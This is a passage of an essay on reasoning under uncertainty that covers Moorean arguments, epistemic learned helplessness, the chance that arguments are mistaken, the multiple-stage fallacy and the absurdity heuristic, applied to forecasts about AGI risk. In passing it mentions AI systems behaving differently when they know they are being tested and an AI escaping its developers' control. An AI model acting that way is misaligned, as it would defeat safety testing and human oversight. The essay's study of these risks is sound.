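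Her main example is special relativity. In the common-sense view, whether a piano recital and a baseball game happened at the same time doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint. According to special relativity, they may be simultaneous in one frame of reference (roughly, the viewpoint of an object moving in a certain way) but not in another, and no frame is the correct one. The neo-Lorentzian theory makes the same predictions about every possible experiment but preserves the common-sense view by adding that one frame is correct. Most physicists and philosophers choose special relativity because it is simpler, so they trust a preference for simple theories more than the common-sense view of time.

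Rinard thinks the same is true of most scientific revolutions. Data rarely prove a theory, so someone can usually devise a rival theory that fits the same data and doesn't contradict common sense.

One objection is that a long record of working bridges and laptops justifies trust in scientists' assumptions, while philosophers' assumptions have no such record. Rinard imagines the first scientist, who has the evidence for relativity but no scientific tradition behind her, and argues that she could still reasonably prefer the simpler theory. The example suggests that an assumption can deserve trust without a track record, but a track record could still justify much more trust, which matters when deciding how much credence to give a conclusion.

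A harder objection, which Rinard grants has some force, is that relativity overturned a belief at the edge of common sense, and perhaps neither science nor philosophy could overturn core beliefs such as "I have hands". She answers by imagining that doctors can cure cancer with a drug made from human hands, and that volunteers trade theirs for perfect replicas. A volunteer wakes after surgery with hands that look and feel the same as before. The volunteer should believe that they are artificial, even though her sensory evidence fits equally well with a conspiracy in which the doctors lied and never operated. To reject the conspiracy, she has to rely on a philosophical assumption about which explanation the evidence supports better.

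The story is a convincing objection to anyone who would keep believing they have hands whatever happened, but it gives less support to purely philosophical arguments. By the time the volunteer uses her assumption, what the doctors told her has already made her much less sure that she has hands. The assumption only has to be stronger than that weakened belief, and it might not be strong enough to overturn the belief of someone who has heard nothing from the doctors.

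Rinard also relies on the idea that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise, but doubts about separate premises add up. Suppose that, before noticing any conflict, a person has 90% credence in a common-sense claim and 95% in each of four premises that together contradict it. Each premise is more credible than the claim, but if the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%, so it is more reasonable to doubt that they are all true than to drop the claim. An argument with fewer or stronger premises could still justify dropping the claim, but a long argument against common sense needs premises much more credible than the belief it contradicts.

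Rinard is more successful against Kelly's appeal to the number of judgments that a principle would overturn. She describes a man who has often expected a fair coin to land tails because it had just landed heads several times in a row. He then learns the principle that each toss is equally likely to come up heads or tails, and sees why it is true. He should keep the principle and give up the judgments, because they all came from the same confusion. Many judgments are strong evidence against a principle only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

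Another of her examples concerns the idea that people should change their beliefs as little as possible. A villager who has never left home spends many evenings listening to a traveller, Alice, and comes to believe hundreds of things about the wider world. Then Bert, a friend who has always been right about who is lying, tells the villager that Alice made everything up. The villager could keep almost all of these beliefs by deciding that Bert is wrong this once. But the villager should believe Bert, because all of those beliefs depended on Alice's honesty, and their number is no evidence that she was honest.

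### Epistemic learned helplessness

A friend of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander once complained that he could not find people to hire who had the basic skill of believing arguments. Applicants could hear a valid argument and still not accept its conclusion. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he republished on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, Alexander argued that most people are right to respond to arguments this way.

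When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he switched sides several more times. Reading other cranks finally helped. They all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

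Psychologists call giving up after repeated failures "learned helplessness". In Alexander's version, a person stops judging arguments in a subject where bad ones have fooled them too often. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Alexander's reading also suggests that people can test their judgment on a subject by reading the best advocates of several mutually exclusive theories. Someone who is persuaded by five of them has been wrong at least four times, so their sense of being persuaded is a poor guide to that subject. It may be a better guide for someone persuaded by only one. Alexander still trusts his own reason on most subjects. He makes an exception only for notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about, though he thinks most people should be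 far more cautious than he is.

He thinks doctors are right to wait for repeated studies before changing their practice, since by some estimates half or more of medical studies are wrong. At the other extreme, he mentions research that found that terrorists are disproportionately well educated and that many are engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer who has never met an argument too hard for him to evaluate has had no reason to learn caution, and may act on a bad argument that someone else would have ignored. This is speculation, which he adds to another explanation he finds good, that engineering teaches people to see the world in black and white.

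A law student who commented on the essay gave an example of a refusal that turned out well. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. Educated people of the time found eugenicists' arguments very convincing, and the only judge to dissent was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about almost everything else. Butler gave no reasons. His Catholic faith may have made him suspicious of eugenics, or he may just have been lucky. People who refuse an argument without explaining why may be right, but others can't learn from them when to refuse other arguments.

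Epistemic learned helplessness also leads people to reject surprising conclusions that are true. Suppose a person hears convincing arguments for 100 startling claims, of which three are true. By rejecting them all, the person is right 97 times but misses the three true ones. If one of those was a warning of disaster, missing it could do more harm than believing the 97 false claims would have done. Alexander accepts this drawback. He writes that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can find out when something everyone takes for granted is wrong. So the habit makes most sense for people who can rely on someone else to check the arguments they ignore.

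The habit is also harder to apply to AI than to ancient history. Alexander could rely on a profession that had studied the Bronze Age for generations and largely agreed about it. A reader who is persuaded first by Muehlhauser and then by Goertzel has learned that being persuaded is a poor guide to what AGI would do, but has no comparable profession to rely on. The reader should return to their earlier credence, which will be no better than their reasons for it. They cannot assume that nothing much will happen, because that is also a claim about the future.

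### Will the coming decades be normal?

Many people who reject arguments about AGI rely on a belief that the coming decades will be broadly normal. "Broadly normal" is vague, but suppose it means that people will still run their own governments and companies, most working-age adults will still have jobs, and living standards will change at roughly the pace of the past century. Someone who is sure of this might treat it as Moore treated his belief that he had hands, and conclude that every argument for an upheaval must contain a mistake.

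In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson (2009) offers a way to test such a claim. He starts with two people who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can accept that person's total without looking for the other's mistake. He argues that people can likewise judge a clash between common sense and an argument by indirect signs of which side has better support. He lists five signs and thinks they explain why Moore's reply to the sceptic is appealing. They also explain why it would be a mistake to reject the atomic theory, on which a brick is mostly empty space, because a brick feels solid. The last column of the table applies his signs to the claim about the coming decades.

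| Sign | "I have hands" | "This brick is solid all through" | "The coming decades will be broadly normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Extremely high | High before atomic theory | High for some people, not for others |
| Agreement | Almost everyone | Almost everyone before atomic theory | AI researchers disagree |
| Beliefs at stake | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Beliefs about solidity | Many beliefs about the future, few about the past or present |
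| Fit with trusted methods | The sceptic undermines most of them | Experiments support the atomic theory | Both sides use data and past trends |
| Ways to explain the feeling away | None that is credible | People confuse "solid" with "has no visible holes" | People could feel the same just before an upheaval |

The claim that the coming decades will be fairly normal is much more like the claim that a brick is solid. People could once reasonably use the solidity of a brick to dismiss flimsy speculation, and McPherson thinks a seventeenth-century inquirer might reasonably have treated it as a Moorean fact. That changed when physicists produced better evidence. Similarly, the fact that most decades have been fairly normal may be a good reason to dismiss a weak argument that AI will soon change everything, but it is a less effective reply to an argument based on measurements.

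Lewis's definition of a Moorean fact also counts against treating a forecast about AI as one. He had philosophical arguments in mind, whereas much of the evidence about AI comes from experiments. He also denied that a person can know that their lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, because it just might win. A forecast that the coming decades will be normal could likewise be very probable without anyone knowing it is true. Moore himself claimed to prove only that his hands existed at that moment and had existed a little earlier. Some philosophers believe that claims like his are too basic for anyone to rationally believe or doubt, a criticism that Lemos calls "Wittgensteinian" in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*. Nobody could plausibly say this of a forecast about jobs and governments.

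How confident people are to begin with affects how much doubt new evidence should leave them with. Suppose researchers find evidence that is four times as likely if an upheaval is coming as it is otherwise. Someone who was 95% confident of normal decades should drop to about 83%. Someone who put the odds that they had hands at a million to one, and who met equally strong evidence against it, should still put them at 250,000 to one. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could lower the first person's confidence. How much it should do so depends on how often such a speed-up would happen in a world that stayed normal.

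People also choose careers, take out mortgages and pay into pensions on the assumption that life will stay fairly normal. McPherson counts it against a new idea if accepting it would require giving up many different beliefs. Rinard's story about the villager suggests that this is often a mistake. A thirty-year mortgage makes sense because the borrower expects the next thirty years to be fairly normal, so the mortgage cannot also be a reason to expect that. McPherson's sign is still useful when the threatened beliefs have separate support. For example, it would count against an argument if it implied that factories could be built instantly, because that conflicts with what engineers have learned from building them.

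The belief that AGI will almost certainly kill everyone does no better on McPherson's signs. Researchers disagree about it, the evidence is indirect, and films or friends could make a person feel sure of it. Someone who holds it cannot dismiss a proposal for making AI safe just because they are surer of disaster than of the proposal's premises. As with the engineer and the perpetual-motion machine, it is fair to ask what result would change their mind. People who expect the coming decades to be normal should be able to answer the same question.

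## Weighing an argument that may be mistaken

Someone who suspects that an argument contains a hidden flaw can estimate how likely the argument is to be sound, decide how confident they would be in its conclusion if it were not, and combine the two into a single credence. They do not have to either accept the conclusion or reject it outright, as Moore did.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

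Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to do this for scientific estimates of unlikely catastrophes. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. That is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. It cannot include the chance that the argument itself is mistaken. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, the full chance of disaster is:

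P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the chance of X if A is true. The first product covers the cases in which the physicists are right, and the second covers the cases in which they made a mistake. Ord and colleagues supposed that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

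The formula also applies to an alarming argument that a reader doubts. Suppose the argument, if sound, implies a 40% chance of catastrophe. The reader thinks it is 30% likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the chance at 2%. The reader's credence should then be 13.4% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2%), which is almost seven times as high as 2%, even though the reader thinks the argument is probably wrong.

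Allowing for error can change the conclusion of a reassuring argument just as much. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% risk of disaster in its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. A reviewer thinks the case is 90% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 20% if it is not. The overall risk is then 0.09% plus 2%, or about 2.1%, some twenty times the developer's estimate. The overall risk would hardly change if more work halved the developer's estimate to 0.05%, but it would fall to about 1.1% if outside checks raised the chance that the case is sound from 90% to 95%.

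The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A). A flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false, so the reviewer has to fall back on what they would have believed without the argument, which for AI may be little more than an intuition. Changing this estimate from 20% to 5% gives a total of 0.6%, and changing it to 50% gives 5.1%, so two reviewers who agree about the entire safety case could still reach totals that differ more than eightfold.

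### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments contain serious mistakes. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious error must be higher, because journals retract a paper only when someone notices the error.

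An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

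These were mostly mistakes in mature sciences. Arguments about superhuman AI rely on ideas that nobody has been able to test on such a system, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of error would be far too optimistic for either side.

A longer calculation also has more places for error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, started running, physicists calculated that the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

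The case for the collider's safety mistakenly treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. They corrected for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The physicists' conclusion held up even though their argument was flawed, which is why it would be a mistake to set P(X|not A) close to 100%.

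Courts could face the same difficulty if asked to stop an experiment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be nearly that sure of having made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it. They agreed that it lowers very high estimates, as it did with the 40% argument above. But almost any fallback figure is higher than one in a billion, so it raises very low estimates. They also answered the objection that their formula would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They replied that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be disastrous. This reply applies to a new AI system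 only if the proposed ways for it to cause a disaster are not credible.

The formula applies to their own paper too. They supposed that their argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, and that if it was wrong, readers should accept the physicists' estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that it was right would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

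The best remedy for this kind of doubt is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a larger accelerator near Geneva, gave three arguments about black holes, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. One was that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately. Another was that if they did not evaporate, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing have only a 1% chance of both failing, provided they would fail for different reasons. Two safety tests could fail for the same reason if both rely on a model not knowing it is being tested.

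### The gut as an instrument

A person can use their intuition like the medical test in the Bayes' rule example only if they know how often it leads them to reject false claims of a given kind and how often it leads them to reject true ones.

Suppose a researcher has studied an argument and gives its conclusion a credence of 75%, but the conclusion feels wrong to them. Suppose also that 80% of false claims and 40% of true ones feel wrong to them. Out of 100 claims they hold at 75% credence, 75 would be true and 25 false, and 30 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones would feel wrong. Since 30 of those 50 claims are true, the researcher should lower their credence to 60%, which still makes the conclusion more likely to be true than false.

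If a colleague intuitively rejects 90% of false claims but also 85% of true ones, their rejection of a claim lowers a credence of 75% in it only to 74%.

| | Credence before | If the gut rejects the claim | If the gut accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut that rejects 80% of false claims and 40% of true ones | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Gut that rejects 90% of false claims and 85% of true ones | 75% | 74% | 82% |

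The last column shows that people can learn something even from an intuition that rejects nearly everything. If someone finds almost every claim about AI ridiculous, their sense that one is right is better evidence than their usual scorn. Similarly, if someone feels alarmed by nearly every new AI system, their alarm is weak evidence, but their calm about one would be worth noticing.

Few people know their own rates. A researcher could estimate them by writing down a gut reaction to each new claim before looking into it, then counting the results once the answers are known. Twenty claims would give only a rough idea, and the rates would apply only to claims of a similar kind.

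Even without a track record, the calculation limits how far an intuition can justify changing a credence. To justify lowering a credence from 75% to 5%, a person would have to intuitively reject false claims at 57 times the rate they reject true ones. If they rejected 80% of false claims, they could reject only about 1.4% of true ones. Anyone who makes that large a change on intuition alone is assuming that their intuition is extraordinarily accurate.

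### Counting the gut twice

The calculation assumes that the researcher reached 75% without relying on intuition, which is hard to do. Suppose an argument has four premises, and the evidence for each would justify 90% if the others were true. The conclusion should then get about 66%. But because the conclusion feels absurd, the researcher gives each premise only 75%, which lowers the conclusion to 32%. The researcher then counts the same feeling again, as an intuition that rejects false claims twice as often as true ones, and ends up at 19%. Counting the feeling only once, at the end, would have given 49%.

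It is reasonable to doubt an argument's premises because its conclusion seems false, as Moore did. The mistake is to give the premises lower probabilities for this reason and then count the same feeling again as further evidence against the conclusion. Someone who feels sure of disaster can make the same mistake in the other direction, by giving each premise a slightly too high probability and then citing the result as independent support for the feeling.

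The same intuition can also be counted twice when using the formula for mistaken arguments. The reader of the 40% argument thought it only 30% likely to be sound. If that was partly because catastrophe seemed far-fetched, the feeling has already helped lower the answer to 13.4%, and the reader should not lower it again for the same reason.

These examples also show that an explicit argument can contain many intuitions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* that people have to guess many of the most important numbers in a speculative calculation, and can often reach whatever answer they want. He doubts that trusting one's intuition about, say, the value of colonising space is always better than trusting one's intuition about the whole decision. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which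 can understate danger when an advocate builds them and overstate it when a protester does.

One way to avoid counting an intuition twice is to have people with opposite feelings about the conclusion rate the premises separately. If they disagree about a premise, each can give the reasons they would still have if it led to a harmless conclusion. Doubts based on those reasons count against the premise. Any remaining doubt comes from intuition about the conclusion, which each person can then count once.

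### Long chains

Many arguments about AI have a lot of steps, and a long chain can be improbable even when every step looks likely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all ten hold is only about 11%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used this method to forecast AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

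| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
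| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The result surprised Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had thought the event much more likely. They admitted that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to get a low answer, so they asked whether their framework was fair.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not use this method at all. His example, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

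Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make when they multiply stages:

- They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had succeeded.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

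The first mistake can be very large. Suppose a project has ten steps, and there is a 75% chance that the team is good. A good team has a 98% chance of completing each step and a bad one has a 26% chance, so the chance of completing any one step is 80% if we don't know which kind of team it is. Multiplying ten of these gives 11%, but the project's true chance of success is 61%, because a good team will probably complete all ten steps. Once the team has completed the first step, its chance at the second is already 92%, and after two successes its chance at the third is 96%.

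One surprising election does not show that the method usually fails. A more cautious reference article, also called *multiple stage fallacy*, describes the fallacy as "purported" and allows that Silver's low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's clearer mistake was to imply that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only an even chance of winning each of the next two.

Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Kaufman explained that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he knew of only one likely route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work,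 and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded some of the criticism. His first attempt had included so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. He asked for more examples of the method's successes and failures before anyone called it a fallacy. That was a fair request, but a business can measure how many customers complete each step, and nobody can do that for cryonics or AGI.

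Dividing an argument into more steps can lower the probability someone assigns to its conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares noted that someone who gives each step about 50% to sound reasonably uncertain will get 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. His own estimates for a three-step version came to 77%. He predicted that he would get a lower figure with six steps, and he got 69%. His beliefs had not changed in between, so the difference came from how he had divided the argument.

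Soares proposed testing such an estimate by also writing the opposite conclusion as a chain of conditions. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are competent. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. If their original chain gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, at least one of the two chains is flawed.

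Carlsmith likes the test but doubts that survival requires all three conditions, since people might solve an easy version of the problem in less than 20 years. He also thinks that some claims have many independent parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. When one hidden cause links several steps, he would make that cause a separate step. For example, Silver could have estimated the probability that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then Trump's chances if he was and if he wasn't.

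This advice seems better than Yudkowsky's. A person who refuses to divide a question into steps still has to estimate the answer, and may overlook a step that is unlikely to succeed. The chain is useful as long as its author also looks for common causes and alternative routes.

Dividing a question into steps can also make disaster look too likely. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. To show how misleading such figures can be, Harms imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year. Over the century, that works out to a 63% chance of extinction. Listing many routes to disaster has a similar effect, which *disjunctive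 arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the same fallacy in reverse. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of disaster, but if all ten depend on the same event, the total could be as low as 10%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid these mistakes. They chose general steps that did not assume any particular design for AGI, and they raised the chances of war and regulation in worlds where AGI was on its way. They also expected AI to speed up the improvement of chips only modestly, because chips were approaching physical limits. A reader who disagrees about that should raise several of their figures together. But the last five steps alone would still limit the total to 38% or less, so a reader who expects AGI by 2043 has to reject those figures as well.

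Their 0.4% needs the same correction as the physicists' one in a billion. The judges of the contest they entered had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Suppose a reader thinks the ten-step framework is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the chance at 25%. The reader's credence should then be about 5%, more than ten times the stated figure, even though the reader finds the argument convincing.

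### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

All these calculations put everything into one model. Karnofsky calls this sequence thinking, in which a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In what he calls cluster thinking, a person draws a conclusion from each of several perspectives and gives less weight to uncertain perspectives. A perspective might be a detailed calculation, expert opinion, or just a resemblance to plans that have failed before.

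Karnofsky illustrates the difference with two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Charity B does research that might improve the odds of people one day colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar, then cuts the estimates to allow for uncertainty. They halve Charity A's estimate twice. They cut Charity B's by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% because the organisation may be less competent, by 80% because experts prefer Charity A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better record. This leaves a quarter of Charity A's estimate and 1/8,000 of Charity B's. Charity B still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times Charity A's, and an estimate based on the whole future of humanity in space could easily be that high.

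Given the same facts, a cluster thinker picks Charity A. They count the calculation as only weak evidence for Charity B because it is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, the experts' opinion and the record of similar charities all favour A, and the cluster thinker trusts these more than the calculation. Karnofsky would give an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as good.

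Cluster thinkers also tend to practise what he calls "regression to normality". The stranger the action an argument supports, the more solid they want the argument to be. By "solid" he means roughly that the conclusion probably wouldn't change if they learned more or improved the model.

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions. A single missing or badly estimated number can ruin a chain of reasoning, and because people tend to overlook obstacles, the mistake usually makes an unusual plan look too good. Successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and do not let one extreme answer decide the result. He also imagines a drunk person who thinks of a clever reason to jump from a height. Adjusting the calculation for drunkenness would not help much, because the drunk person would be choosing the adjustment. A firm rule against doing anything so strange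 would work better. Such a rule also makes it harder to justify serious and obvious harm now with speculative benefits later.

But Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because most people do too much regression to normality. People can inspect and criticise a chain of stated steps, while a cluster thinker often cannot explain how they weighed their perspectives. A chain can also lead to a new idea that experts and past experience would both have ruled out. Karnofsky at first resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks, which looked to him like naive chains of logic. He later decided that their supporters had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. His solution is to use sequence thinking to explore a subject and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

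When cluster thinkers find no fault with an argument but still give it little weight, repeating that it has no visible flaw is unlikely to change their minds. It helps more to investigate the argument's most uncertain premise, or to find a different kind of evidence for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues similarly advise looking for independent arguments.

### When a limit on weight goes wrong

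Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can mean ignoring one that is both true and very important. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Robert Wiblin imagined that people believe the solar system is all that exists, and that a space charity scores five out of five for the size of its possible impact. Then astronomers discover 100 billion galaxies. The possible impact is now vastly greater, but the charity's score can't rise, so the decision doesn't change. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers would be right more often than sequence thinkers but would fail in the cases that mattered most. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged, and that sequence thinking leads to some choices that are plainly irrational and not just unlucky.

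Which of them is right depends on whether larger claims are less likely to be true. Suppose an argument that one plan is 10 times as good as another is 10% likely to be sound. An argument that it is 100,000 times as good would deserve the same weight only if it were 0.001% likely to be sound. A probability that low may be reasonable when someone has reached the larger figure by multiplying guesses, since bad guesses can produce figures of any size. It is much less reasonable when the size comes from a measurement, as it does with Wiblin's galaxies. A limit on weight is therefore a useful rule for guesswork, and people should relax it as the evidence improves.

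Nick Beckstead raised a more practical objection. Suppose most of the arguments against an action are that it would be odd, rude and against company policy, but one uncertain argument is that it could cause a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method that would let the meltdown argument be decisive, however uncertain it was. An engineer who can describe a way for an AI system to escape its developers' control is in a similar position, even if releasing the system looks right from most other perspectives. Regression to normality would not settle this case, because releasing a product is normal for a company but creating a machine more capable than people would be very strange.

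Cluster thinking also makes it easy to avoid changing one's mind. Helen Toner noted that when someone loses one argument and immediately produces another, they may be weighing many perspectives or may just be making excuses. Karnofsky admitted that he often cannot tell which. Beckstead worried at least as much about making such excuses himself. A person with ten reasons for a belief can lose one and feel safe with the other nine, so he suggested re-examining the rest whenever one fails badly. Someone who expects AI to change little, or to kill everyone, would then check whether the other nine reasons were ever convincing on their own, or only because of the same gut feeling.

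## Dismissing a future because it sounds absurd

Someone who practises regression to normality wants better evidence for a strange conclusion than for an ordinary one. Many people go further and reject a conclusion just because it is strange. They are using the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that a claim that sounds absurd is false. It works well in daily life, where people can safely ignore a story about an egg unscrambling itself. How well it works for forecasts depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions come true.

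### When the heuristic misleads

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described three situations in which the heuristic leads people astray:

- They have a theory that should overrule their first impression. Someone who knows why most things fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, however odd that seems.
- They have other abstract evidence, such as statistics, but the feeling of absurdity stops them from using it. Yudkowsky's example was research suggesting that extra spending on medicine has no effect on health, which people reject because medicine obviously cures the sick.
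- The world changes so much over the period in question that what looks normal now is a poor guide. Yudkowsky thought this was usually true of forecasts fifty years ahead.

In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge over shares in his company. His accusers cited his "absurd" statements that people would be able to send a human voice across the Atlantic before many years had passed. Engineers transmitted speech across the Atlantic in 1915.

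Yudkowsky thought some futures were impossible. Many events of the twentieth century would have sounded absurd in the nineteenth, but he knew of none that violated conservation of energy, a law physicists already had in 1850. One reader pointed out that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, and that physicists had to start counting mass as a form of energy. The amended law still rules out perpetual motion.

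His boldest claim was that over the last few centuries, people who used the heuristic would have done better to say "I don't know", because it led them to rule out what actually happened. Another reader objected that he was counting only the absurd-sounding things that had happened. Dismissing the absurd predictions might have worked fairly well across all the predictions made in 1900, including the many that failed.

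Both could be right, depending on how firmly people dismiss a prediction. A standard way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened, so a higher score is better. Suppose three people each judge ten absurd-sounding predictions. One gives every prediction a 1% chance, another gives 10%, and the third says "I don't know" and gives 50%.

| Chance given to each prediction | Score if one of the ten comes true | Score if two come true |
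|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If one prediction in ten comes true, the person who dismissed them all still does better than the one who said they didn't know, but if two in ten come true, the dismissive person does much worse. They do equally well at about 15%. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if more than about 15% of such predictions come true, and a list of famous surprises can't show that because it leaves out the predictions that failed.

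### Alexander on Neom

Scott Alexander once made fun of Neom, a planned Saudi city with a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. This made a critic uneasy, and Alexander believes things that many people find absurd, including that AI is dangerous. He defended his use of the heuristic in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, arguing that every argument relies on a sense of absurdity somewhere. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that by studying other Saudi construction projects, but then he would be assuming that nobody in Saudi Arabia was hiding an amazing new way to build.

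He thinks a writer addressing the public can stop arguing at the first point the audience accepts. Ridicule is no use when readers are divided. When he was young, a friend recommended a book that claimed scientific proof of extrasensory perception, and the only rebuttals he could find called the idea absurd without answering the studies.

It is harder to know when to stop while thinking alone. Alexander offered some parts of what he called a "mediocre answer":

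- Record predictions and check them. Someone whose 1% events happen a third of the time is dismissing things too quickly.
- Look again when a trusted person asks.
- Occasionally investigate something that seems certain.
- Ask why the claim came up at all.

A guess that a random number below a million will be 282,058 deserves no investigation, because nobody had a reason to make it. Neom deserved some investigation because the Saudi government planned to spend $500 billion on it. Alexander thought he could explain the plan without supposing it was sound, since the king was a megalomaniac and people were afraid to object. He admitted he hates arguments of this kind and thinks they always fail. As a debunking argument, it leaves open whether the cost and the engineering are realistic.

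Keeping a record is the most useful of these suggestions, but it takes years to help with long-range forecasts. Studying past disputes can help sooner, because researchers already know who was right and can ask what the doubters knew when they objected.

### Atomic energy

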